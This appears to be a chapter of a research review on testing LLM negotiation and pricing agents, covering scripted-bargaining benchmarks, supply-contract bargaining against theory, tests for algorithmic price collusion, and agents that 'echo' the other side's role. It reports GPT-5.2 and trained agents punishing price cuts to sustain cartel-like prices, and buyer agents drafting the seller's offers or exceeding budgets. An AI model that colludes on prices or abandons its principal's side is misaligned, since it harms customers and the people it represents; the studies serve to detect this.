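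The models' ranking also changes when the bargaining gets harder. Zhang and colleagues sort the feasible cases into five levels of difficulty, based on how narrow the range is, how hurried the candidate is compared with its counterpart, and how aggressive the counterpart is. The ranking stays close to the overall one on the first four levels, but on the hardest its correlation with the overall ranking falls to 0.62. Claude Opus 4.6 drops from 0.78 on the easiest cases to 0.45 on the hardest, where Gemini (0.51) and Gemma (0.48) lead. A firm that buys on thin margins should look at the hardest cases first.

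Small differences can matter more over a series of purchases. In a longer version of the test, which Zhang and colleagues describe on their project page, a model starts with $100 and makes up to 50 purchases in a row while paying running costs. GPT-5.5 was among five models that ended with $380 to $443 on average. Grok, whose surplus efficiency is almost the same as GPT-5.5's, ended with $110 and went bankrupt in one session. Each model played only four sessions, though, so one bad session could explain much of the difference.

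### Reading the counterpart

All 13 models kept less surplus against Candid and Expressive counterparts, whose messages reflect their stance, than against the uninformative Taciturn and Strategic ones. A good negotiator should benefit from the extra information. The loss ranged from 0.009 for GPT-5.4 to 0.072 for GPT-5.5, with a median of 0.044. Zhang and colleagues conclude that friendly messages lead models to concede too much and that pressure makes them brittle.

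The fixed rules give a reason for doubt. They can't read, so informative messages should make no difference to them. But averaging their published scores in the same way gives a loss of 0.039 for the 10% rule and 0.033 for the 1% rule, though only 0.002 for the 30% rule. The counterparts' traits were drawn at random separately for each family, so the families with informative messages may have contained harder cases. All 13 models faced the same cases, so their agreement can't rule this out.

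Zhang and colleagues also tested three models with messages turned off. Results without messages matched or beat those with messages against every family except Strategic. This partly supports their view, but the runs without messages had 40 cases per family instead of 100. A clean test would run the same cases with and without messages.

As they negotiated, the candidates also reported their beliefs about the counterpart's limit, urgency and stance. For the frontier models, the combined error in these beliefs stayed flat or grew over the ten rounds. Estimates of stance were the weakest. A perfect stance forecast scores zero, and one that gives each of the three stances a one-third chance scores 0.333. Of the ten models with published stance scores, seven scored worse than 0.333 and the best scored 0.324.

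Some of this is excusable, because two of the families reveal nothing about their stance in their messages, and the easy cases have already ended in a deal by the later rounds, leaving mostly difficult ones. Developers should still check a model's account of its opponent before letting other software act on it.

### Inference, uncertainty and control

A poor price can come from misjudging the counterpart or from acting badly on a correct judgment. To separate the two, Zhang and colleagues calculated a reference strategy, called the oracle, by working backwards from the last round to find the best move in each situation under the script's rules. The oracle isn't given the counterpart's hidden traits, but it updates their probabilities correctly after every move. It is also given the tone and posture behind each message directly, which is a small advantage over any real candidate.

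They then ran the candidates with different amounts of help. Suppose a model earns an average of 12 per negotiation on its own, 13 when given the correct probabilities, and 17 when told the counterpart's actual limit, urgency and stance. The reference strategy earns 20. The gap of 8 between the unaided model and the reference strategy splits into 1 for inference, 4 for uncertainty and 3 for control.

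| Model | Inference (%) | Uncertainty (%) | Control (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 18 | 53 | 29 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1 | 130 | −31 |
| Grok 4.20 | 18 | 82 | about 0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | −6 | 8 | 98 |

The parts add up to 100% of each model's gap, but a single part can be negative. GPT-4o-mini did slightly worse with the correct probabilities than without them. Claude Opus 4.7 beat the reference strategy when given the counterpart's traits. This is possible because the strategy rounds prices and traits to a coarse grid.

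If the inference part of the gap is large, the model is drawing the wrong conclusions from the offers it sees. The developer can write a small program that estimates the counterpart's limit from those offers, and add the estimate to the prompt. This would barely help Claude Opus 4.7, because even perfect estimates closed only 1% of the gap.

When uncertainty is the main cause of poor bargaining, the model bargains badly with only probabilities to go on, though it bargains well when it is given the facts. The obvious remedy is to supply more information, such as the supplier's past prices or a competing quote. The developer can also tell the model to test the counterpart with small concessions before settling. Some of the loss is avoidable even without new facts, because the reference strategy also has to work with probabilities.

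A model that fails on control can't use accurate information even when it has it. More information therefore won't help GPT-4o-mini, which also has by far the largest gap. The developer should choose another model, or let ordinary software set the prices and use the model only to word the offers. If the 30% rule set the prices, the agent would keep twice as much surplus as GPT-4o-mini did.

All of this measures how a model plays against one known program. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* instead compares the outcome with the one economic theory predicts between two rational parties.

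### Building the test on a buyer's own catalogue

A firm can replace the artificial prices with its own. For each product, it supplies a reference price, the historical low and high prices, and a short description for the candidate to read. It also supplies the lowest and highest prices allowed in each category. The script and scoring stay the same.

Zhang and colleagues tried this with 831 Amazon products and 11 of their models. Claude Opus 4.6 came first and GPT-4o-mini last, as in the main test. The rank correlation between the two tests was 0.90, or 0.87 without GPT-4o-mini. Surplus efficiency fell by about 0.1 for both Qwen and Kimi and rose by 0.03 for Gemini. The ranking therefore changed little despite a large change in prices, but both tests use the same script, so the correlation can't show whether the ranking would hold against a different opponent.

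Anyone copying the design should fix two problems first. One is that the reference price reveals whether a deal is possible. It always lies between the two limits when a deal is possible, and above the buyer's maximum and below the seller's minimum when none is. The candidate sees both the reference price and its own limit, so a buyer with a maximum of $90 and a reference price of $100 could work out before the first message that no deal is possible. In a real market, the same reference price wouldn't rule out a deal, because some suppliers would sell at $85. Zhang and colleagues suggest that real product details make hopeless cases easier to recognise, but the way the cases were constructed may be enough to explain why they are easier to recognise.

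The other problem is that the script measures everything against the full range of prices in the category, which was about $1,700 wide for the typical Amazon case. By the published formula, a neutral seller of moderate urgency with a minimum of $120 would open between about $390 and $1,190. In round 3, an extra $20 above its minimum would raise its chance of accepting by less than two percentage points. Setting the allowed prices for each product separately, for example from half to twice its reference price, would make the script behave more sensibly.

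### The script is also an assumption

The acceptance rule is strange even on the original scale. In round 3, the neutral seller with a minimum of 40 has a 40% chance of accepting exactly 40, although the deal gains it nothing, and only a 75% chance of accepting 65. By round 10, the chance of accepting 40 is 62%. The seller also never walks out over a low offer before round 5. A model facing such an opponent does better if it starts far from the opponent's likely limit and moves slowly.

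The top models did just that. In one negotiation, Claude Opus 4.6 was the seller, with a minimum price of 49.6, and the buyer's maximum was 82.6. Claude opened at 88, came down to 79 by the fourth round and sold at that price, keeping 89% of the surplus. A human buyer might have taken 88 as an insult or bought from someone else. The script can't switch to another seller, and it keeps no record of earlier negotiations.

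Nothing the candidate writes affects the script's prices either, so skilled persuasion doesn't help. A model can also reveal its maximum budget without losing anything, though the haggling experiment suggests that doing so costs buyers money against other language models. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the script isn't an estimated model of human behaviour, and they leave tests with people for later.

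*PrefBench* (2026), in which language models sell to simulated buyers who hide what they are willing to pay, shows how much the simulator can matter. The models closed more than 99% of deals but earned far less than a simple concession rule. They mostly settled at once instead of bargaining over several rounds, and turning on reasoning in a run of 100 negotiations didn't change that. In TERMS-Bench, by contrast, all but one of the models beat the rules. The models and prompts also differ between the two benchmarks, so the reversal can't be attributed to the script alone, but anyone who claims that language models out-bargain simple rules needs to specify the opponent.

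A scripted test is still the best way to find out why a model bargains badly, because the tester can change one rule at a time. Before choosing between the finalists, a developer should rerun them against a seller that rarely accepts offers near its minimum price, and against one that leaves after an extreme opening offer. If the order of the finalists changes, the developer needs to know which seller behaves more like the firm's real suppliers. Records of past negotiations can help, since they show how often suppliers walked away and how quickly they lowered their prices.

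## Supply contracts and price competition: testing play against theory

Chen Liang and Fasheng Xu of the University of Connecticut compare language models' bargaining over supply contracts with economic theory in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, a study of 9,840 negotiations between models. A comparison with theory doesn't depend on the rules of any particular program.

### A contract with a hidden fact

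In their game, a seller makes a product for $30 a unit and the buyer resells it for $60. They bargain over how many units the buyer takes and how much it pays in total. The buyer knows whether demand will be high (around 80 units) or low (around 40), while the seller knows only that the two are equally likely. They take turns making offers for up to ten rounds, and both get nothing if they fail to agree.

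The quantity ordered changes the total surplus, unlike the price of a single item. An extra unit costs $30 to make and brings in $60 if it sells, so it is worth making as long as its chance of selling is at least one half. The best order therefore equals average demand, which is 80 units when demand is high and 40 when it is low. These orders create surpluses of about $2,161 and $961. An order of 60 would reduce the surplus by about $366 in either case. In this study, efficiency means the share of the largest possible surplus that the two sides create together, whereas surplus efficiency in TERMS-Bench counts only what the candidate keeps.

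Liang and Xu varied the buyer's demand (high or low), who opens (buyer or seller) and how patient the two sides are (four pairs of values). They ran all 16 combinations (2 × 2 × 4). This factorial design lets them measure the effect of patience, for example, over an even mix of demand levels and openers. In the main experiment, nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba each bargained with a copy of itself 15 times for each combination, for a total of 2,160 negotiations. The strongest were GPT-5.2, Gemini-3-Pro and Qwen3-Max, all of which now have successors.

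Patience is a number between 0 and 1. Each side multiplies its profit by its own patience once for every round after the first, so waiting a round loses 10% of the profit for a side with a patience of 0.9 and 60% for a side with 0.4. Each side's prompt states both numbers.

### What rational parties would do

The benchmark is a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, in which each side makes its best move given its beliefs about the other, updates those beliefs correctly after every offer, and expects the other side to do the same.

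A buyer with high demand who posed as one with low demand, hoping for a smaller bill, would have to order about 40 units and give up the sales on another 40. In the benchmark this is too expensive, so the size of the order reveals the buyer's demand and leaves little to negotiate. A buyer who opens gets a deal in round 1, whatever its demand. When the seller opens, a buyer with high demand accepts in round 1, and a buyer with low demand makes a counter-offer that the seller accepts in round 2. The average over these four cases is 1.25 rounds.

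Who gets more depends on patience. In the simplest version of the theory, with nothing hidden and no limit on rounds, the proposer offers the responder exactly what the responder could get by waiting a round and making its own offer. If the proposer's patience is *p* and the responder's is *r*, the proposer keeps (1 − *r*) / (1 − *pr*) of the surplus. If the buyer's patience is 0.4 and the seller's is 0.9, a seller who proposes keeps 0.6 / 0.64, or 94%, and a buyer who proposes keeps 0.1 / 0.64, or 16%. In the full benchmark, where demand is hidden, this buyer gets an average of 13%.

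### Nearly all the surplus, but late

| | Models | Benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Negotiations ending in agreement (%) | 98.9 | 100 |
| Rounds to agreement | 2.98 | 1.25 |
| Efficiency (%) | 95.4 | 100 |
| Discounted efficiency (%) | 66.2 | 96.4 |

The last row accounts for delay. Suppose a deal is worth 100 in round 1 and both sides have a patience of 0.8. It is worth 80 in round 2 and 100 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 64 in round 3. Two agents that find the ideal contract in round 3 therefore score 100% on efficiency and 64% on discounted efficiency. When the two sides differ in patience, each one's profit shrinks at its own rate. An even split of 100 in round 3 is worth 8 to a buyer with a patience of 0.4 and 40.5 to a seller with a patience of 0.9.

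The models rank differently when efficiency is discounted for delay. Qwen3-Max reached 98.7% efficiency but took 3.75 rounds on average, and its discounted efficiency of 50.8% was the lowest of the nine models. Gemini-2.5-Flash, an older and weaker model, also reached 98.7% efficiency but took 2.45 rounds on average, and its discounted efficiency of 79.3% was the highest.

These losses are hypothetical, though, because two models exchange offers in seconds and the researchers chose the penalty for each round. Liang and Xu themselves describe discounted efficiency as a stress test. When they removed every mention of patience from the prompts, the models took 4.02 rounds instead of 3.39 and were about as efficient as before, which is a sensible response when delay carries no penalty. A firm should estimate how much a round of delay matters to its own business before it penalises a slow model.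 The delay is close to zero if software handles both sides, but each round could take a day if a manager approves each offer.

Some of the slowness comes from haggling over the price after both sides have settled on the right quantity. Buyers who made the first offer asked for 77.8 units on average when demand was high and 41.6 when it was low, so the offer revealed their demand. Sellers who made the first offer proposed 60.5 units on average. Liang and Xu take this as a sign that the sellers chose a quantity between the two instead of designing an offer that only one kind of buyer would want.

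The efficiency score also misses deals that lose money for one side. In one negotiation, a buyer with low demand proposed 40 units for $2,400 and reasoned that this left it a small profit. Its expected revenue was only $2,160.63, so it would have lost $239.37 on average. The deal would still score as perfectly efficient because 40 units was the quantity that maximized total surplus. Such money-losing deals made up 36.2% of GPT-4o-mini's agreements and 20.0% of Qwen2.5-14B's, but none of the three strongest models'. Buyers made the mistake more often than sellers. A seller can find its minimum by multiplying the quantity by $30, while a buyer has to calculate expected sales under uncertain demand. A test that gives the model its reservation price can't reveal this weakness, so a firm whose agent will have to calculate its own limit should include cases that require that calculation.

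### Who sells, and to whom

The three strongest models also bargained with one another. The table shows the buyer's average share of the surplus, including self-play for comparison. Each figure covers 240 negotiations.

| Seller | GPT-5.2 buys (%) | Gemini-3-Pro buys (%) | Qwen3-Max buys (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 37.9 | 54.3 | 59.1 |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 43.0 | 53.9 | 61.2 |
| Qwen3-Max | 66.4 | 79.0 | 91.4 |

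Swapping the roles of two models changed the buyer's share by 7 to 18 percentage points. For example, Gemini got 79.0% when it bought from Qwen, while Qwen got 61.2% when it bought from Gemini.

In self-play, Qwen's buyer took 91.4%, and the rest of the table shows that Qwen both buys well and sells badly. Every buyer got its best deal from Qwen, and every seller gave Qwen the largest share. Liang and Xu rank Gemini as the strongest buyer across companies, with an average of 66.7% against 60% for Qwen, but Gemini's average includes purchases from Qwen, the weakest seller, and Qwen's doesn't. Qwen did better against the same sellers, although its lead over Gemini when buying from GPT-5.2 is close to the margin of error. Qwen was also slow to buy from the other two companies' models, taking more than four rounds with each.

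Self-play confounds another of their results in the same way. When Liang and Xu raised the retail price to $120, GPT-4o-mini earned an average of $2,782 as a buyer and GPT-5.2 earned $2,059. They infer that a more capable buyer doesn't necessarily earn more. But each model was buying from a copy of itself, so GPT-4o-mini may have faced a worse seller. When GPT-5.2 bargained with the weaker GPT-5-mini, it got more than GPT-5-mini did in the same role, whether as buyer or seller.

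Liang and Xu attribute these differences to the company behind the model, but the company is a poor guide to how a particular model will behave. The buyer's share in self-play ranged from 52.7% to 91.4% across three Qwen models, a wider spread than the 30-point gap between the Qwen and OpenAI averages. A firm should test the exact model it plans to use, in the role it will play, and against the models its suppliers use if it can identify them.

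### The patience in the prompt

Patience had the largest effect on the buyer's share. In Liang and Xu's calculation, four factors (the buyer's demand, who opens, patience and the model's tier) together explain 15.4% of the total variance in that share. Patience alone explains 13.8% of the total, which is the 90% of explained variance that Liang and Xu report. The calculation leaves out the provider and the individual model, so their effects are part of the unexplained variance, along with chance.

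The effect is still large in practice.

| Buyer's patience | Seller's patience | Buyer's share in the benchmark (%) | Buyer's share among the models (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 51 | 51.5 |
| 0.7 | 0.9 | 25 | 51.3 |
| 0.4 | 0.9 | 13 | 40.2 |
| 0.9 | 0.4 | 91 | 70.9 |

Changing two numbers in the prompt moved the average buyer's share from 40% to 71%, while replacing GPT-5.2 with GPT-5-mini in self-play moved it by only four percentage points. The models followed the theory only loosely. They stayed closer to an even split than it predicts, and lowering the buyer's patience from 0.9 to 0.7 had almost no effect, although in theory it should have halved the buyer's share.

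A firm can write any level of patience into its agent's prompt, whatever its true patience. To test whether misstating it helps, Liang and Xu assumed that the principal's true patience was 0.9 and tried prompts with 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4. As sellers, all nine models did best on average with the true value. As buyers, GPT-5.2 and the three Gemini models also did best with the true value, but the other five did better with a lower one. GPT-5-mini's average payoff rose by 234 and GPT-4o-mini's by 278, although in theory a reputation for impatience should weaken a buyer.

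In these tests the seller's prompt also stated the buyer's patience. A real supplier wouldn't see the buyer's instructions, so part of the effect may disappear in deployment. Picking the best of three averages also tends to overstate that setting's effect, since each average came from only 15 negotiations per condition. A firm that wants to adjust its buyer's patience should choose the setting on one batch of negotiations and confirm it on another.

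The main consequence for screening is that a model's bargaining strength depends on its prompt and can't be measured apart from it. If one candidate is told "there is no rush" and another "we need this by Friday", the comparison may mostly measure the prompts. The tester should give every candidate the same production prompt, then rerun the finalists with more and less urgent versions. The negotiation format can also affect the result. When Liang and Xu allowed only numerical offers, the buyer's share for GPT-4o-mini rose from 39.8% to 64.1%, while GPT-5.2's barely changed. Other instructions can also change an agent's behaviour after deployment.

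### Why a high price proves little

Buyers often collect several quotes and rely on the sellers to undercut one another. This may work less well if language models set the sellers' prices, because several studies have found pricing agents charging more than competition would allow. Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, point out that a high price alone doesn't show that the agents are colluding. A cartel needs enforcement, which means that if one member undercuts, the others respond in a way that makes undercutting unprofitable.

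In the pricing game, two sellers with a cost of $1 a unit set their prices at the same time each period, and the cheaper one attracts more customers. If each seller maximises its own profit, both charge about $1.47. A single owner of both firms would charge about $1.93. Tran and Yu's price index is 0 at the $1.47 price and 1 at the $1.93 price.

Without any training in the game, the small open-weight model Qwen3-0.6B charged more than $7 on average, earned 13% of the competitive profit and did not respond to its rival's moves. An index of high prices would wrongly flag its poor pricing as collusion.

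Their paired deviation test directly measures how a seller responds to a rival's price cut. The tester stops a running market and copies it, including each agent's history and notes and the random seeds that determine the models' sampling. In the copy, the tester forces one agent to cut its price by 10% for one period, then lets both versions continue. Suppose both sellers were charging $1.81 and the forced cut takes one of them to $1.63. If the other seller charges $1.63 in the next period of the copy but $1.81 in the original, it has matched the whole cut, and its response is 1.00. The two versions are otherwise identical, so the cut must have caused the difference.

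Even without a cartel, a seller would normally respond to a rival's price cut. In this game, the price that maximises the seller's own immediate profit falls by about 29% to 44% of the rival's cut, so only a larger drop can be evidence of punishment. The tester also checks whether the rival's cut was profitable over the following periods.

Shared seeds work less well through a commercial service. With no cut, two copies gave the same answers in 94–98% of calls when Tran and Yu ran the models themselves, but in only 23–45% through OpenAI's interface. These mismatches add noise rather than bias, so a tester can compensate with more repeats.

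### Changing the currency, and agents that can't collude

Tran and Yu also run a parameter sweep that changes the scale of costs and prices. If every cost and price is ten times larger, rational sellers charge ten times as much and the price index stays the same. One version of Qwen3-0.6B had learned to add a fixed markup of half a dollar to its cost, which gives almost exactly the competitive price when the cost is $1. With a cost of $10, the competitive price is about $14.73, but the model charged $10.50.

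A placebo agent can't collude because it is instructed that only the current period counts. A supposed sign of collusion that also appears in the placebo is therefore not evidence of collusion. Earlier work had treated a link between a seller's price and its rival's previous price as evidence of punishment. In Tran and Yu's runs, this link was stronger in the placebo version of the open-weight model gpt-oss-20b than in the ordinary one.

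They also check that the test can detect punishment when it exists. When they told agents based on Qwen3-8B to hold the monopoly price and punish any cut, the test detected a strong response.

### What trained agents and GPT-5.2 did

Tran and Yu trained agents based on Qwen3-0.6B by reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat choices that earned a high profit. Some agents trained against copies of themselves, some against a program that always charged its rival's last price, and some against a program that often undercut its rival. They then had each trained agent compete against a copy of itself.

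| Agent, competing with its own copy | Price index | Share of a 10% cut the rival followed | Share a seller maximising current profit would follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B trained against itself | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0.41 |
| Trained against the price copier | 1.17 | 0.00 | about 0.36 |
| Trained against the undercutter | 1.16 | 1.00 | 0.36 |
| GPT-5.2, untrained in the game | 1.23 | 1.01 | 0.37 |
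| GPT-5.2 placebo | 0.01 | 0.45 | 0.40 |

The agents trained against the price copier and those trained against the undercutter both charged about $2 and earned about 1.5 times the competitive profit, so their prices and profits were too similar to distinguish them. But in the first pair, nothing enforced the high prices. A seller that cut its price by 10% gained because the other didn't react. In the second pair, the rival matched the cut in full, and the seller that made it lost money. This enforcement was fragile, since it appeared in only four of nine training runs and cuts of up to 5% were still profitable.

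GPT-5.2 matched price cuts without any training in the game. Only two of its eight sessions settled at cartel-like prices, although its average price index of 1.23 resembles that of a successful cartel. In another session, both sellers charged so far above the monopoly price that they earned only 61% of the competitive profit. Average profit over the eight sessions was 1.14 times the competitive level, but eight sessions are too few to distinguish this from no gain.

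The matching itself is better established. Even if the three tests in each session count as one observation, the model's response stays above 0.77 of a price cut, about twice that of a seller maximising its current profit. When Tran and Yu rebuilt one of the cartel-like sessions with the placebo's instructions, the model matched only 0.40 of a cut, even though it could still read its own earlier plan to match any cut. It seems to have matched cuts because future profits counted, rather than out of habit.

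What the agents wrote did not reliably show whether they would retaliate. GPT-5.2 mentioned price wars or retaliation in 46% of its responses and did retaliate, while several open-weight models mentioned them in up to 16% of theirs and never retaliated. All the GPT-5.2 runs and tests cost $109, so a firm can afford to check what a model does instead of relying on its explanations.

A firm choosing a pricing agent may not want the most strategic one. Two agents that reliably match each other's price cuts can keep prices high at customers' expense, and it is unclear how far competition law, which targets agreements between people, would apply. The firm should at least test whether its agent behaves this way before deploying it.

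The same method would work for a bargaining screen. The tester saves a negotiation after round 4 and copies it, then changes the seller's last offer in the copy from 92 to 85. A buyer that makes the same next offer in both versions is following a fixed schedule, however shrewd its messages sound. Running unchanged copies shows how much the buyer's offers vary by chance. As a placebo, the tester tells the buyer that the seller draws its offers at random, so the buyer can't infer anything from them. If the buyer still follows the seller's offers just as closely, it is probably anchoring on the number rather than drawing inferences about the seller.

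### People, language models and a Bayesian program

Traders can also earn similar totals while behaving differently. In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had 216 people trade coloured chips in groups of three for real money. Each player started with ten chips of each colour. Green chips were worth $0.50 to everybody, but each player had private values for the other colours. Players took turns proposing swaps, three each. The researchers then repeated the games from the same starting positions with separate groups of GPT-4o agents, Gemini 1.5 Pro agents (both 2024 models), and a purpose-built Bayesian program that updated its estimate of the others' values after every trade or refusal.

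In the version with three colours, people achieved 59% of the largest possible total gain and GPT-4o achieved 62%. People mostly offered about as many chips as they asked for. The language models often gave away more than they requested, and some of their proposals would have lost them money. The Bayesian program asked for more than it gave and was often refused, but it did best, achieving 74–80% depending on the number of colours.

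The group's total gain can't show whether a player is too generous. Suppose a blue chip is worth $0.20 to Ann and $0.90 to Ben, and a green chip is worth $0.50 to both. If Ann gives Ben four blue chips for two green ones, Ann gains $0.20 and Ben gains $2.60. If she gets six green chips instead, she gains $2.20 and Ben gains $0.60. The total is $2.80 both times. In a group of identical agents, whatever one agent loses by being too generous goes to another, so the group's score doesn't fall. But when an agent trades with outsiders on behalf of a firm, the firm loses that money.

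### When the counterpart isn't rational

An equilibrium strategy is the best reply to a counterpart who also plays the equilibrium, but real counterparts often don't. In the supply contracts, when the buyer's patience was 0.4 and the seller's was 0.9, theory predicted a 13% share for the buyer, but the models playing buyer got 40% because the sellers didn't press their advantage. A buyer playing the equilibrium strategy would probably have given up most of that gain. When the three strongest models played each other, Gemini-3-Pro's share as a buyer exceeded the benchmark by the most on average. A screen that rewarded closeness to the theory would have penalized it for getting good deals.

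The Bayesian program has a similar weakness. It assumes that others will accept any trade that leaves them better off. This is true of its own copies but may not be true of people, who might refuse a profitable but lopsided offer because it seems unfair. Qian and colleagues never mixed the groups, so nobody knows how the program would have fared with people.

But the objection applies only to the parts of the theory that depend on what the other side does. A buyer should never agree to pay $2,400 for goods that will bring in $2,161, whoever is selling. Choosing the quantity that creates the most surplus also leaves more to divide with any counterpart. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* includes an even clearer case, an auction in which it is best to bid exactly what the item is worth, whatever the other bidders do. In 30 trials each, one model always bid its exact value, while the other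 did so only 3.3% of the time, though it was usually close. The item went to the right bidder in every trial, so checking only who won would not have revealed the difference.

A screen can therefore treat a loss-making deal, a wasteful quantity, or a wrong bid in an auction of this kind as an outright error. It shouldn't pass or fail a model on how closely the division of surplus or the number of rounds matches an equilibrium. For those, the tester should compare candidates by what they earn against counterparts like the ones they will meet.

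That is hardest when the counterparts are people. Liang and Xu matched models only with other models, and Tran and Yu used models and programs. A firm whose suppliers negotiate in person would have to run its own trial, perhaps with a few of its experienced buyers playing the supplier and keeping part of what they win.

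## Agents that slip into the other side's role

The tests so far measure how well a buyer's agent buys, but when both sides are language models, the buyer's agent may stop acting as a buyer. In *Echoing*, a Salesforce study, Shekkizhar, Cosentino and colleagues (2025) describe agents that give up their assigned role and start to talk, and sometimes make offers, like the other side. They call this form of drift echoing.

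In one hotel booking, the hotel's agent offered a late checkout for another $20, bringing the room to $160 a night, and asked whether the customer wanted to go ahead. The customer's agent, running on Gemini-2.5-Flash, replied, "Excellent! I've saved that offer for you." It told the hotel which room it would be getting and asked if it could help with anything else. The hotel's agent then confirmed the booking, although the customer's agent had answered its question with another question. In a procurement case, an o3 agent that was supposed to buy lithium-ion cells formally proposed selling the supplier 100,000 of them at $3.20 each.

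One customer agent told the hotel, "I've saved that offer for you." The customer agents did have a tool for storing offers, but by saying "for you", the model seems to have mistaken the hotel for its user. Another customer agent, running on Gemini-2.5-Pro, reasoned privately that "the user wouldn't care about my utility score", apparently also meaning the hotel. Developers train chat models mainly to serve the person who writes to them, and Shekkizhar and colleagues suspect that this is why the models have trouble playing the customer.

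### Rates from 5% to 70%

The researchers paired each of 22 customer models with each of three seller models, GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Gemini-2.5-Pro, for 66 configurations. The 22 customers are versions of nine models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta, with each reasoning setting counted separately. Each pair booked a hotel room, traded a car or negotiated industrial supplies, and a medical consultation served as a non-commercial comparison. Each agent had private goals, a private scoring rule and its own tools, and saw only the other's messages. A conversation ran until the task was complete or each agent had taken 12 turns.

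| Customer model | Conversations with echoing (%) |
|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 64–73, depending on the task |
| GPT-4o | 58 for cars, 25 for hotels, 17 for supplies |
| GPT-4.1 | 5–13, depending on the task |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11.5 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 9.1 |
| GPT-5 | 2–10, depending on the task |

Neither size nor general ability predicts these rates well, since a small Llama model did much better than GPT-4o. Reasoning also helped little. Models with reasoning echoed in 32.8% of conversations on average, compared with 37.7% for models without it, and the rates at low, medium and high effort were within 0.2 percentage points of one another. But in the voting games described earlier, turning reasoning on sharply reduced the number of deals that broke a party's minimum. Reasoning models check their arithmetic, but the reasoning that Shekkizhar and colleagues read rarely included a check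 of which side the model was on.

Customer agents slipped into the other side's role more often than seller agents in all three commercial tasks. The difference may partly reflect the choice of models, because the researchers chose three strong models with low echoing rates as sellers, while the customers included the models that echoed most. A fair comparison would have the same models play both roles. Until someone runs one, a firm screening a purchasing agent should assume that customer agents are at greater risk.

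The samples are also small. The researchers report at least ten runs per configuration and just over 2,500 conversations in total. Ten runs of 66 pairings on four tasks would come to 2,640, so they can't also have run every prompt version ten times. A model that echoes in a quarter of its conversations has about a 6% chance of not echoing in any of ten. The samples are large enough to support the large gap between Gemini-2.5-Flash and GPT-5, but not the order of the models with low rates. All nine models now have successors.

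### Long conversations, or the moment of confirmation

The first off-role message came at turn 7.6 on average. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) reviews earlier work that found models departing from their instructions within eight rounds. One suggested cause is that the instructions have less influence on the model as the conversation gets longer.

Another explanation that fits the Salesforce figures is that a customer agent that has just agreed to a room may continue with the most familiar next line, even if the seller would normally say it. Conversations with echoing lasted 9.6 turns on average, so the slip typically came about two turns before the end, when someone has to read back the terms and confirm the order. That is normally the seller's job.

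A tester can separate the two explanations with a scripted counterpart that refuses to settle before turn 15. If the slips still come around turn 8, the cause is probably the length of the conversation, and if they move to the end, it is probably the confirmation. Either way, a test that stops after a few rounds, or as soon as the two sides agree on a price, will miss most of the slips. The supply-contract negotiations in the previous section averaged about three rounds.

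### Slips that still end in a deal

Shekkizhar and colleagues looked for echoing only in the conversations that ended in a transaction, about 93% of the total. A test that only counts deals would therefore have scored every case of echoing they found as a success. They can't say whether echoing also causes negotiations to fail, because they left out the other 7%.

They argue that echoing leads to worse terms, but they don't compare prices with and without it, and the conversations they print are mixed evidence. Their hotel prompt gives the customer a budget of $150 and values a late checkout at $3. If the same prompt applied in the booking above, the agent paid $20 for something worth $3 to the customer and went $10 over budget. But a Gemini-2.5-Pro agent got a room for $140 with breakfast and late checkout included, and it didn't tell the hotel "We look forward to welcoming you" until after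 the booking. A car buyer that was talking like a dealer offered to "include" a $500 camera and named a total of $35,000, which was $1,000 below what the dealer had asked, and the dealer agreed.

The researchers also give an example of an agent that kept its role, a hotel booking by Claude Sonnet 4. It spoke like a customer throughout and agreed to $175 a night, which would be $25 over the same budget.

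A screen therefore has to score role and price separately. It should also record whether the slip came before or after the agreement. It is embarrassing when an agent makes a good booking and then welcomes the hotel as if the hotel were the guest, but a purchasing agent that drafts the supplier's offer may bind its principal to terms nobody chose.

### Stronger prompts and a declared role

The three prompt versions gave the customer agent increasingly explicit instructions. The minimal one described it as a "customer agent" booking a hotel room, a term a model could confuse with customer service. The second told it to act as someone who needs a room and is looking for good value. The third added that it represented only the customer's interests and wasn't responsible for the hotel's revenue or occupancy. Gemini-2.5-Flash stayed between 64% and 73% with all three. The OpenAI models responded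 unevenly, improving in some cases.

Reminding agents of their role during the conversation failed completely. Every few turns, the software added a line restating the agent's identity to the end of the agent's own last message in its history. The model then copied the format into messages that the other side could see, and still slipped into the wrong role. One customer agent told the hotel that its reservation was confirmed and ended the message with a heading about reasserting its identity, followed by "You are a customer agent."

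Structured responses worked better. On every turn, the agent had to fill in two fields, a short description of its role and then its message, and the software passed on only the message. Echoing fell to 9% on average. However, the researchers tried this only on GPT and Claude Sonnet models, because Gemini didn't support tools and structured output together. The 9% therefore excludes Gemini, which echoed the most, and includes GPT-5 and GPT-4.1, which rarely echoed anyway, so it isn't comparable with the 70% at the top of the range.

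The role field adds almost no overhead, and ordinary software can block any message whose stated role is wrong. But an agent can state the right role and still write a message that doesn't fit it. *ATC* (2026) proposes a stricter control that scores each finished message before it enters the conversation and has the agent rewrite any that don't fit its role. In its pilot data, agents that left their own role tended to move towards another agent's, with a correlation of 0.76 between the two measures. This supports checking specifically for the counterpart's behaviour as well as for odd behaviour in general.

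### How far to trust the judge

Reading 2,500 conversations by hand is slow, so the researchers used GPT-4o to check each full transcript. The prompt described both roles and listed signs of a slip, such as a customer saying "We have availability". Its output identified whether any message belonged to the other role, which agent wrote it, and which such message came first. The tester can then compare the turn of the first slip with the turn of the agreement.

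People then labelled 150 conversations, about half of which the judge had flagged, without seeing its verdicts. The verdicts matched their labels 91.1% of the time. The published rates, however, correspond to 90 conversations, not 150. People confirmed echoing in 39 of the 45 that the judge flagged and found it in two of the 45 that it passed.

On a common sample, GPT-4o flagged echoing in 28.0% of conversations, Claude Haiku in 40.9% and GPT-4.1 in 46.2%. Shekkizhar and colleagues' human check suggests that GPT-4o's figure is about right. At a flagging rate of 28%, its false alarms and misses nearly cancel out, leaving a true rate of about 27%. The other judges were therefore probably flagging too much, although Shekkizhar and colleagues read the gap as a sign that their own rates may be too low. Any judge's counts need correcting against a sample that people have labelled.

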